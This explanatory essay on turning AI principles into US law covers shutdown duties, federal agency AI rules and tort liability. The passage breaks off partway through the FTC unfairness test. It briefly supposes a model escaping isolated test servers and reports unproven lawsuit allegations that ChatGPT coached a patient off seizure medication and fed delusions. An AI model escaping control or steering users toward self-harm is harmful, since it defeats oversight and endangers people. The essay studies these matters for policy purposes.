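# Writing Basic AI Principles into US Law: Harm Avoidance, Rights, Transparency, Human Override and Shutdown

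## What does it mean to turn an AI principle into a law?

AI principles are general statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Technology companies, the White House, the Pentagon, the OECD and many others have issued lists of them. The lists overlap a good deal, and common principles are that AI should avoid harm, respect people's rights, be transparent and stay under human control, which usually includes people being able to override a particular decision or shut down a whole system. These principles create no legal obligations. A statute, which is a law that Congress or a state legislature enacts, can create them, but its drafters first have to decide several things that a principle can leave open.

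One recent list of AI principles, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, came out of a January 2026 meeting at a New Orleans hotel. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought together about 90 political, religious and community leaders there, as the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes. The Future of Life Institute published the declaration on March 4. It has 33 principles under five headings, according to Hardin's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026). By early December the campaign's site, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), listed 908 people and 313 organizations as signatories, including the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the AI researcher Yoshua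 Bengio. Figures in Silicon Valley and the White House regard the Future of Life Institute's work as doom-mongering that would hand China the lead, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) states that humans should have "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems" and that powerful systems "must have mechanisms that allow human operators to promptly shut them down." An introductory line states that the signatories agree "with the spirit" of the clauses. That qualification probably helped attract signatures, since Bannon and Rice can both endorse an off-switch while the text leaves open who would pay for it, who would control it and what would happen to a company without one. Some of the other clauses are already closer to law. The liability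 clause names developers and deployers, and another calls for criminal penalties for executives. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) from the campaign group Ekō seeks further signatures to give lawmakers "a political mandate to pass laws" and leaves the drafting to them.

The best-known ancestor of these lists is the three laws of robotics from a 1942 short story by Isaac Asimov. *Humanizing Automation* (2021), a book review, reprints them. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. A robot under these laws would obey an order to switch off, because obedience ranks above self-preservation, unless switching off would let someone come to harm.

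Legislatures address laws to people and companies, because a court cannot fine or jail a model. Asimov's laws were addressed to the machines themselves. The legal scholar Jack Balkin made this difference the focus of a 2016 lecture, *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*. Balkin calls the belief that a little person with intentions sits inside the machine the "homunculus fallacy", and argues that the laws that matter are "directed at human beings and human organizations, not at robots themselves". Balkin's own three laws are duties that businesses and other operators have toward their customers and the public. Much of the declaration is still worded like Asimov's laws, with requirements placed on the AI itself. "AI must be transparent", for instance, doesn't mention a company, so a drafter who wants to enact it must first decide which company it binds.

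### Six questions for the drafter

An enforceable duty needs answers to six questions: who owes the duty, what triggers it, what conduct it requires, how to judge compliance, who enforces it, and what the remedy is for a breach. The off-switch clause, shortened to "humans must be able to shut powerful AI down promptly", is a good test case, though the answers depend heavily on how companies run their models.

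Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Stored weights do nothing. To run the model, a provider loads copies of the weights onto many servers with specialised chips, often in data centers that another company owns. The servers then perform inference, which means passing a user's request through the weights to produce an answer piece by piece. Users of a hosted model never hold the weights. They send requests through an app or a programming interface, and the provider's software checks each account before it lets a request through. The provider can therefore cut off one customer, close the interface to all of them, halt inference on the servers or, most drastically, erase the weights. None of these steps undoes what the model has already started elsewhere, such as a program running on a customer's machine. By contrast, anyone who has downloaded the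 weights of an open-weight model can run inference on their own hardware, and the developer cannot shut those copies down.

The first question is who owes the duty, and the answer depends partly on who runs the model. A developer that hosts its own model can stop it. When a hospital or software firm runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer can't stop it, but that deployer can. A cloud company that rents servers to either one could also shut the model down, perhaps without knowing which model it was stopping. The drafter must also say which developers the law covers. An official can't look up whether a model is "powerful", so bills usually substitute a quantity, such as the computing power or money used for training.

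A shutdown law could impose two duties, each with its own trigger. The duty to keep a shutdown capability ready must start at a definite moment, which could be when training begins, when the company's own staff first use the model, or when the public gets access. The duty to use that capability needs a separate trigger, perhaps a government order or evidence that the developer has lost control of the system. The words "be able to" in the declaration's clause create only the first duty, so a company could comply fully without ever shutting a system down.

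Defining the required conduct raises engineering questions. "Shut down" might mean blocking customers while the model keeps running inside the company, or halting every copy, including versions that customers have adapted for their own products. "Promptly" is also hard to define. A model that is breaking into other computers may need to be stopped in far less than an hour, while a hospital that relies on the same model for triage may need far more than an hour to switch to something else.

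Compliance with a shutdown requirement is hard to judge because an off-switch can sit unused for years. A regulator could accept a written plan or require a drill in front of an outside auditor. The legislature could instead leave the matter to a court, which would decide after a failure whether the company had taken reasonable precautions. Leaving it to a court is the easiest option to draft, but it gives the least warning.

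The choice of enforcer matters for similar reasons. A federal agency might employ engineers who can understand a drill when they watch one. State attorneys general have lawyers and broad powers, but also many other responsibilities. Private lawsuits are a poor way to enforce this duty because a plaintiff in federal court has to show an injury, and a missing off-switch doesn't injure anyone until someone needs it.

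Lawmakers also have to choose a remedy. Damages compensate people who were harmed, a fine punishes the violation itself, and a court order can keep a model off the market until the company fixes the defect. If the fine is small compared with the revenue from an early release, a company may decide to just pay it.

With one set of answers, the law might require a company that trains a model above a stated computing threshold and offers it to the public to keep, from the first day of release, the means to halt all inference on servers under its control within one hour. The company would have to demonstrate this ability to an independent auditor every year and pay the federal regulator a civil penalty for each day it lacked it. The numbers are illustrative, and many of the declaration's signatories would dispute them. This version also does not cover a model that the company uses only internally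 or a copy that somebody has downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act is one attempt by legislators to write a duty of this sort.

### Rules and standards

The one-hour limit in that illustration is a rule, whereas "promptly", the word it replaced, would have been a standard. The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. A legislature decides what a rule requires when it issues the law, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires later, when it judges what somebody did. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats precision as a separate matter, so a rule can be crude or very elaborate.

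Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out the right conduct in advance, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Suppose that writing a rule costs R and writing a standard costs a smaller sum S, and that each application costs r under the rule and a larger sum s under the standard. Over n applications, the rule is cheaper when R + nr < S + ns, that is, when n > (R − S)/(s − r). Speed limits govern millions of drivers every day, so the savings in applying them far exceed the cost of setting a number. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, which on this arithmetic favours a standard.

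The arithmetic leaves some things out, however. A standard gets its meaning from decided cases, and there will be few cases if it covers few companies. The first court to decide what "promptly" means for an AI shutdown may well do so after a shutdown has failed. Kaplow also notes that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out beforehand how it applies to them. When the regulated companies are few and large, each can influence the eventual standard through its own practice, because judges and regulators tend to look at what the rest of the industry does. Companies have less room to influence a fixed deadline, at least once it is law.

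Rules fail by covering cases they should exempt and missing cases they should cover. A one-hour shutdown limit would apply to a harmless model whose sudden disappearance would hurt people, and a 50-minute response would comply even if a model needed to be stopped within one minute. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of both specific rules and broad principles. The US biosafety manual for laboratories specifies where to put handwashing sinks, while British financial firms must show that fair treatment of customers is central to their business.

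Weak enforcement also affects the choice between rules and standards. When a government leaves a clear rule unenforced, companies can see that it lacks the capacity to act, and they can break the rule to some extent without punishment. Under a standard, inaction is harder to interpret because the government may have judged the conduct acceptable. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, show in a theoretical model that this uncertainty may keep companies complying even when the state could not have punished them. This is one reason for a new AI regulator with few staff to prefer standards, though the uncertainty will not deter a company for long if it has guessed that the regulator is weak.

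### Which documents bind whom

A well-drafted duty still needs legal force, and American officials and companies issue several kinds of document that look alike from a distance.

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature | Everyone within its terms, private companies included | A later statute repeals it, or a court strikes it down |
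| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; companies only where existing law gives the president power over them | Any later president revokes it |
| Agency guidance | A federal or state agency | Nobody directly; it explains how the agency reads the law or what it recommends | The agency withdraws it |
| Voluntary pledge | A company or group of companies | Nobody as such, though a company that misleads customers about its pledge may face a deception claim | The company drops it |

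Agencies can also issue regulations that bind companies, but only where a statute gives them that power. A state statute binds companies under the state's jurisdiction unless federal law displaces it.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of very large AI models to report to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025 without a vote in Congress. Other executive orders govern how federal agencies use AI. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology is guidance that companies are free to ignore.

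Efforts to make AI developers follow safety principles have relied heavily on voluntary pledges. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary safety commitments from leading developers, and the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Developers have since proposed more demanding pledges. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each laboratory set limits based partly on how well its models predict text, and promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks of the measure (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Such a pledge could take effect long before Congress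 passed any legislation, but a company that abandoned it under competitive pressure would probably break no law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to accept that pledges are not enough. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #197* that a recent Amodei essay sets out what AI legislation should include, as well as steps the company has taken on its own.

### Half-measures, and the case for generality

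Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, argued against relying on principles in testimony before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 12, 2023. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hartzog (2023) described four popular approaches as "half-measures": transparency, reducing bias, ethical principles, and giving individuals control over their data. He thought all four were worth having but warned that lawmakers might adopt them and think they had done enough.

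Hartzog argued that transparency about a system does not give anyone the power to change it. A person who learns that software rejected their application may have no way to contest the result. On ethics, the argument is that companies readily promise to avoid practices that were never part of their business, but stay silent about the doubtful ones that make money. They can also point to an ethics board when a legislator proposes something firmer, so principles can delay law as well as fall short of it. Hartzog drew on the law professor Ryan Calo, who complained in 2021 of being "awash" in AI principles while the law hardly changed.

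Hartzog asked Congress for legal duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality toward the people AI systems affect. He also asked for bright-line rules and outright bans on some uses, including emotion recognition and fully automated hiring and firing. Binding law also had support within the industry. At the same hearing, Microsoft's Brad Smith asked for licenses for advanced models and an independent agency to oversee them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

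Schuett and colleagues take the opposing view, arguing that principles are more "future-proof" than technical detail and that legislators can write them before anybody knows which safety practices work. They advise governments to begin with high-level requirements, such as that frontier systems be safe and secure, and to move toward specific rules as knowledge improves. The two views conflict less than they first seem to, because neither side is defending an unenforced declaration. What Schuett and colleagues call principles would be mandatory, and regulators and outside parties would closely watch how developers comply, so in the usual legal vocabulary they are standards.

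They disagree, however, about who should fill in the content. Schuett and colleagues would have developers do much of it at first because developers know the most, though they concede that this can leave gaps in accountability. Hartzog expects companies to produce self-serving definitions and wants lawmakers to make the hard choices. The answer depends largely on how closely a regulator could supervise a frontier laboratory. Schuett and colleagues make their advice conditional on such assumptions, including that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that someone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start.

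Events since 2024 lend some support to the case for generality. Biden's executive order used 10^26 operations of training computation to pick out the largest models, and the European Union's AI Act used 10^25. Even then, Schuett and colleagues warned that computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for risk. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. McCandlish added that a law relying on that figure alone could miss capable models. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25.

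A duty on "the most capable models" would not have gone out of date in this way, though any developer near the line could have disputed whether it was covered. As a compromise, Congress could set the duty, the enforcer and the penalty in the statute and authorise an agency to revise the threshold as training methods change. That would meet most of Hartzog's objection, since companies would no longer define their own obligations, but the agency would need staff who can tell when the threshold is out of date.

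## Which of these principles already bind federal agencies?

Most of these principles already bind civilian federal agencies in their use of AI, and agencies must stop using certain systems that lack the required safeguards. These duties do not cover how companies train or release AI. Presidents and the White House budget office created most of the duties, and Congress has put only a small part of them into statute.

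### From an executive order to a statute

President Trump's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) set nine principles for civilian agencies that design, buy or use AI. Their AI must be lawful and respectful of the nation's values; purposeful and performance-driven; accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient; understandable; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; transparent; and accountable.

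The order's monitoring provision covers both human override and shutdown. It states that "[m]echanisms should be maintained to supersede, disengage, or deactivate existing applications of AI" whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with their intended use or this order." However, this sentence uses "should", while the one before it, on regular testing, uses "shall". It also does not specify who decides that an application has gone wrong or how quickly anyone must act.

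The order's instructions on existing systems were firmer. Each agency had to list its AI uses every year and check them against the order. Within 120 days of finishing the list, it had to adopt a plan to make each application comply with the order or retire it. Agencies then had to "strive" to carry out the plans within another 180 days, as far as existing resources allowed.

Three years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that several agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), still needed to write those plans. Only five of the 20 agencies that reported AI uses had given complete information about each use, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). GAO made 35 recommendations on these and other federal AI requirements. Agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*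 (2025). The order does not cover the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department, which has its own "Responsible AI" program, described in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026).

Congress gave part of the order statutory backing in the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act*, which became law on December 23, 2022 within the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023. The act directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and management, to make each agency keep an inventory of its current and planned AI uses. Agencies must publish these inventories "to the extent practicable".

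Congress gave the nine principles much less force. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The 2022 act adds that OMB must "consider" the principles when it writes that guidance, along with advice from academia, industry and others. OMB could therefore consider the deactivation clause, leave it out and still comply with the act. Only transparency became a fairly definite statutory duty, and even there OMB decides how agencies publish. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify some kinds of use on a form instead of describing each one, but still required them to report every high-impact use individually.

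Much of the act is also temporary. The inventory requirement began in early 2023 and lasts five years, until around February 2028. A separate provision requiring OMB to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data expires on December 23, 2027. The duty to consider the principles has no end date. H.R. 8516, a bill in the current U.S. Congress, would put agency AI officers and further OMB guidance into statute, also with a sunset clause. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first.

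### OMB's test for high-impact AI

Most of the detailed duties come from OMB. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's March 2024 memorandum with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). The new memorandum kept the earlier requirements for testing, impact assessments and monitoring, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

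An agency first decides whether a use of AI is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition also covers effects on access to jobs, housing, credit and government services, and on critical infrastructure and sensitive government information. M-25-21 lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, biometric identification by law enforcement, immigration risk assessments and federal hiring. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition. The agency must then publish a summary of that decision, as far as law and policy allow.

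For each high-impact use, the agency has to follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the system for adverse effects and for changes in how it works or how people use it.
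4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, "when practicable", a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
6. Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Let users and the public submit feedback.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality." This requirement is much firmer than the 2020 wording and is the closest thing civilian agencies have to a general shutdown rule. But it binds the agency as a deployer, so an agency can comply by no longer using a commercial model, even if the vendor keeps running it for other customers.

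The practices have two exceptions. Pilot programs are exempt if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer, although the agency must still apply the practices where it can. The chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a particular system, after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

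GAO has criticised the content of this guidance and agencies' compliance with it. A GAO-convened panel identified ten privacy challenges in using AI, and OMB's guidance fully addressed two of them (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*). One gap was how agencies should audit systems that process sensitive information.

### Compliance after the April 2026 deadline

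M-25-21 appears to have remained in force throughout 2026. OMB still listed it among its memoranda in July, and DHS adopted the memo's definition of high-impact AI in a directive that took effect in September. Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

There is no complete public count of the high-impact uses that met the deadline. The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies and reported mixed results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said its only high-impact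 use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Five departments, including Justice and DHS, had neither replied nor posted an update.

Published waivers were very rare. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, which had waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory even though it did not class the tool as high-impact. Agencies can avoid all seven practices by deciding that a use is not high-impact, so the rarity of waivers probably does not mean that agencies found the practices easy to follow. The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system.

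The share of AI uses that agencies label high-impact varies widely. It was 59% at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security, but below 1% at the Department of Health and Human Services, which put two of its nearly 450 uses in the category, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* Differences in the agencies' work explain some of this variation, but they explain a health department's low share less convincingly, since the definition of high-impact expressly includes effects on human health.

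Much of the disagreement is about the words "a principal basis". DHS has argued that some of its tools fall outside the category because a person reviews the output. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) calls this defense a fallacy. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but a footnote adds that AI can contribute to a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it. The Office of Personnel Management took a similarly narrow view of hiring in August 2026, when it advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). But if software ranks 500 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20, the software has in effect rejected the other 480, even though a human makes the hire.

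DHS posted its updated inventory in July, three months late. The inventory listed more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages of deployment. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the border agency had downgraded a tool for checking travelers' identities without giving a reason, and had deleted the risk information it had entered. DHS did give a reason for downgrading another tool, a database of visa applicants, saying that it works as a search function and is not a principal basis for any decision.

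An inventory can also be complete without being very informative. GAO concluded in February 2026 that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. Checking that every field has an entry would not establish whether the entries are accurate or show the public how well a system works.

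The September directive also lets the DHS chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its list of prohibited uses. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* notes that a waiver must comply with law and government-wide policy, so the officer cannot use this power to avoid M-25-21's requirements. But some limits exist only in the directive, and critics quoted in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* object that the officer could lift these without review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without telling Congress.

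### Principles that bind through contracts

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House published in October 2022, was explicitly non-binding and named no enforcer or penalty. It set out five principles for companies and governments: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Center for American Progress' *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* (2024) grouped it with other White House work that had focused largely on broad principles and on the government's own use of AI. Some of the same ideas do bind agencies today, because M-25-21 requires human review and appeals for high-impact decisions.

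The Trump administration's "unbiased AI" principles took effect much faster because they were attached to contracts. An executive order announced them in July 2025, and in December OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, set out how agencies should apply them when buying large language models. The first of the two principles, "truth-seeking," means that a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality," means that it should act as a nonpartisan tool and that its developers should not intentionally build political judgments into it, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

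Agencies must put these terms in every new order for a language model and, where practicable, add them to existing contracts. Vendors supply documents such as acceptable-use policies and technical descriptions of the model, and must give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. For some uses, an agency can also ask about safety filters, bias tests and system prompts, which are the standing instructions a vendor gives a model. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires after two years, according to Kraus. Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI* points out that a vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract.

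This approach codifies a principle through procurement. A company accepts the principle as a condition of sale, so the president can apply it to private developers without a new act of Congress. Agencies could require a shutdown capability in the same way. But the terms don't bind developers that don't want federal business, and the next administration can rewrite them. Some principles are also easier to enforce than others. An agency can easily check whether a vendor has handed over a document, but people will disagree about whether a model's answers are ideologically neutral.

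### Can a private person enforce any of this?

Members of the public mostly cannot enforce these principles against agencies in court. Executive Order 13960 expressly creates no right enforceable in court against the government. M-25-21 states that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public", and the Advancing American AI Act contains no provision for private lawsuits. Enforcement falls to OMB and the agencies' own officials, while GAO can only recommend changes. The enforcer and the remedy are the weakest of the six elements of an enforceable duty here.

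Someone harmed by an AI-assisted decision can still challenge the decision itself. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal court can set aside a final agency action that is arbitrary or contrary to law. A person who lost a benefit might cite the agency's failure to test its software as evidence that the decision was arbitrary, though that failure alone would probably not be enough for a lawsuit.

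The inventory requirement is a somewhat better target for a lawsuit, because courts can also order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, more than three years after the act passed, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. GAO responded with a recommendation, which the agency accepted. A private plaintiff would have had to show that the missing inventory injured them, and then overcome the qualifier "to the extent practicable".

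Contract terms may offer another route to enforcement through the False Claims Act. The Act lets a private whistleblower sue on the government's behalf when a contractor knowingly makes false claims for payment, and keep part of any money recovered. The falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay. Fiddler AI, which sells software for monitoring AI, reads M-26-04 as making compliance with the two principles material to payment, though a court would not have to treat that label as decisive. If a court agreed that compliance was material, an engineer who knew that a vendor had lied to an agency about its model could have a case, but a member of the public who received a slanted answer would rarely have the evidence to bring one.

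## What would a legal duty to do no harm require?

A law that simply prohibited AI from causing harm would prohibit most useful AI. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Some answers will be wrong, and some people will act on them. OpenAI could make the model refuse every medical question, but then someone who would have learned that their chest pain was urgent might stay home. A literal ban would also be hard to apply when harm has more than one cause. If a user commits a crime after long conversations with a chatbot, the user is plainly responsible, but it is less clear whether the developer is too.

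US law prohibits unacceptable risks instead of prohibiting all harm, which allows for useful things that sometimes hurt people. A drafter could borrow any of four existing tests for acceptable risk: reasonable care, defective design, the Federal Trade Commission's test for unfair practices, and the "general duty" of employers to keep workplaces safe.

### Reasonable care

Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which courts award damages. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused them an injury. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

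The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B < PL.

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on isolating the servers where it tests a new model. Without isolation, there is a 1% chance that the model gets out and causes a $1 billion loss. If isolation would remove that risk entirely, PL is 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10 million, and a developer that doesn't spend the $2 million is negligent. If isolation would only reduce the chance from 1% to 0.9%, it would prevent an expected loss of 0.001 × $1 billion, or $1 million, and the developer could reasonably do without it. The isolation is worth its cost if it lowers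 the chance by at least 0.2 percentage points.

The result depends on P, and nobody has accident records for a model that is still in training. A developer that honestly estimated the chance at 0.1% would calculate an expected loss of $1 million and would not pay for the safeguard. B is uncertain too, because it should include what users lose when a safeguard blocks harmless requests. In practice, juries rarely see the formula and instead decide what a reasonably careful company would have done.

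A company's limited wealth also weakens the incentive. If the developer in the example had only $100 million, it could lose no more than that in court. Its own expected loss from skipping the precaution would be 0.01 × $100 million, or $1 million, half the cost of the precaution. A court would find the decision negligent, but only after the accident, and most of the victims' losses would go uncompensated.

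Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability because it is flexible enough to cover stolen model weights, open-weight releases and models used only internally. But negligence law protects people against purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, so a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent may have no claim. Plaintiffs also have to find out what the company did wrong, which is expensive. Ramakrishnan would have courts extend the duty of care to AI conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, and let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction.

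Ramakrishnan also describes how liability discourages developers from investigating risks, which neither change would fix. A test that reveals a danger can become evidence against the company that ran it. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation before release as well as lawsuits afterwards. Legislators have sometimes written the "reasonable care" standard into AI bills, as in California's vetoed SB 1047 and the original version of Colorado's 2024 AI law.

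### Defective design

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. California's Supreme Court adopted strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, in a 1963 case about a power tool. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts that the court wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of injuries from defective products, rather than injured people who are "powerless to protect themselves". A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, an inadequate warning or its design. Design matters most for AI because a harmful answer usually comes from a model working as its developer built it.

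Courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the first, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. The second test is close to Hand's formula, so liability for design defects is less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests.

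The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, are trying to prove that OpenAI had an alternative design. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan to take their daughter off her seizure medication and that she died as a result. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behavior, models must refuse to reproduce copyrighted text, and users can't override that rule. The Model Spec's guidance on medical advice has less authority. According to IBTimes UK, the family's lawyers argue that the copyright rule shows OpenAI knew how to build the guardrail Wan needed. The family's allegations are unproven.

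The parents' design claim is much easier to bring if ChatGPT is a product, and courts haven't settled whether it is one. In 2023, a California state judge dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product. In another social media case that year, a federal judge declined to classify whole platforms and examined their features one at a time. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to the National Law Review.

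### What courts have decided so far

The main rulings of 2025 and 2026 let cases proceed without deciding whether an AI developer was liable. In the most important, in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims for defective design and failure to warn to go forward against the chatbot company Character Technologies. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son's suicide.

Lawyers disagree about what the Garcia ruling decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as a rejection of the company's blanket argument that software falls outside product liability. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the judge left open whether the chatbot was a product. The order accepted that the app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it. The ruling is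 a useful but limited precedent for plaintiffs. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, along with four related cases, so no jury or appeals court tested it.

Many of the suits against OpenAI, 12 at first, are now in one San Francisco proceeding that the court named the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the motion to combine them described eight, five of them over deaths, including those of a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old. Four of the eight rely on negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety law can itself establish a lack of care, and all four cite California's law against aiding or encouraging suicide. The families were still fighting over whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to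 a San Francisco Courtroom* on December 1.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions, and the two estates sued OpenAI separately, one in state court and one in federal court. In April 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the federal suit, ruling that the state suit was not reason enough to do so (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

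Courts may soon issue decisions that say more about the law. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed the shooter's first account in June 2025 without telling the police, although the plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account had recommended telling them. In November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss 41 suits over the shooting. It argues that it had no duty to warn because it isn't a licensed psychotherapist, that ChatGPT is a "dynamic online service", not a product, and that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). If the judge accepts the first two arguments, the plaintiffs will lose much of their negligence and product liability claims.

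OpenAI is making a similar argument in Florida, where families are suing over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It contends that ChatGPT can't be a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on November 25 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too.

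### Tests that government enforces

Private suits have to wait for an injury. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act earlier, because the law against unfair business practices covers conduct that is merely "likely" to cause harm. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), the FTC can declare a practice unfair only if the practice passes all three parts of a test:

1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
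2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
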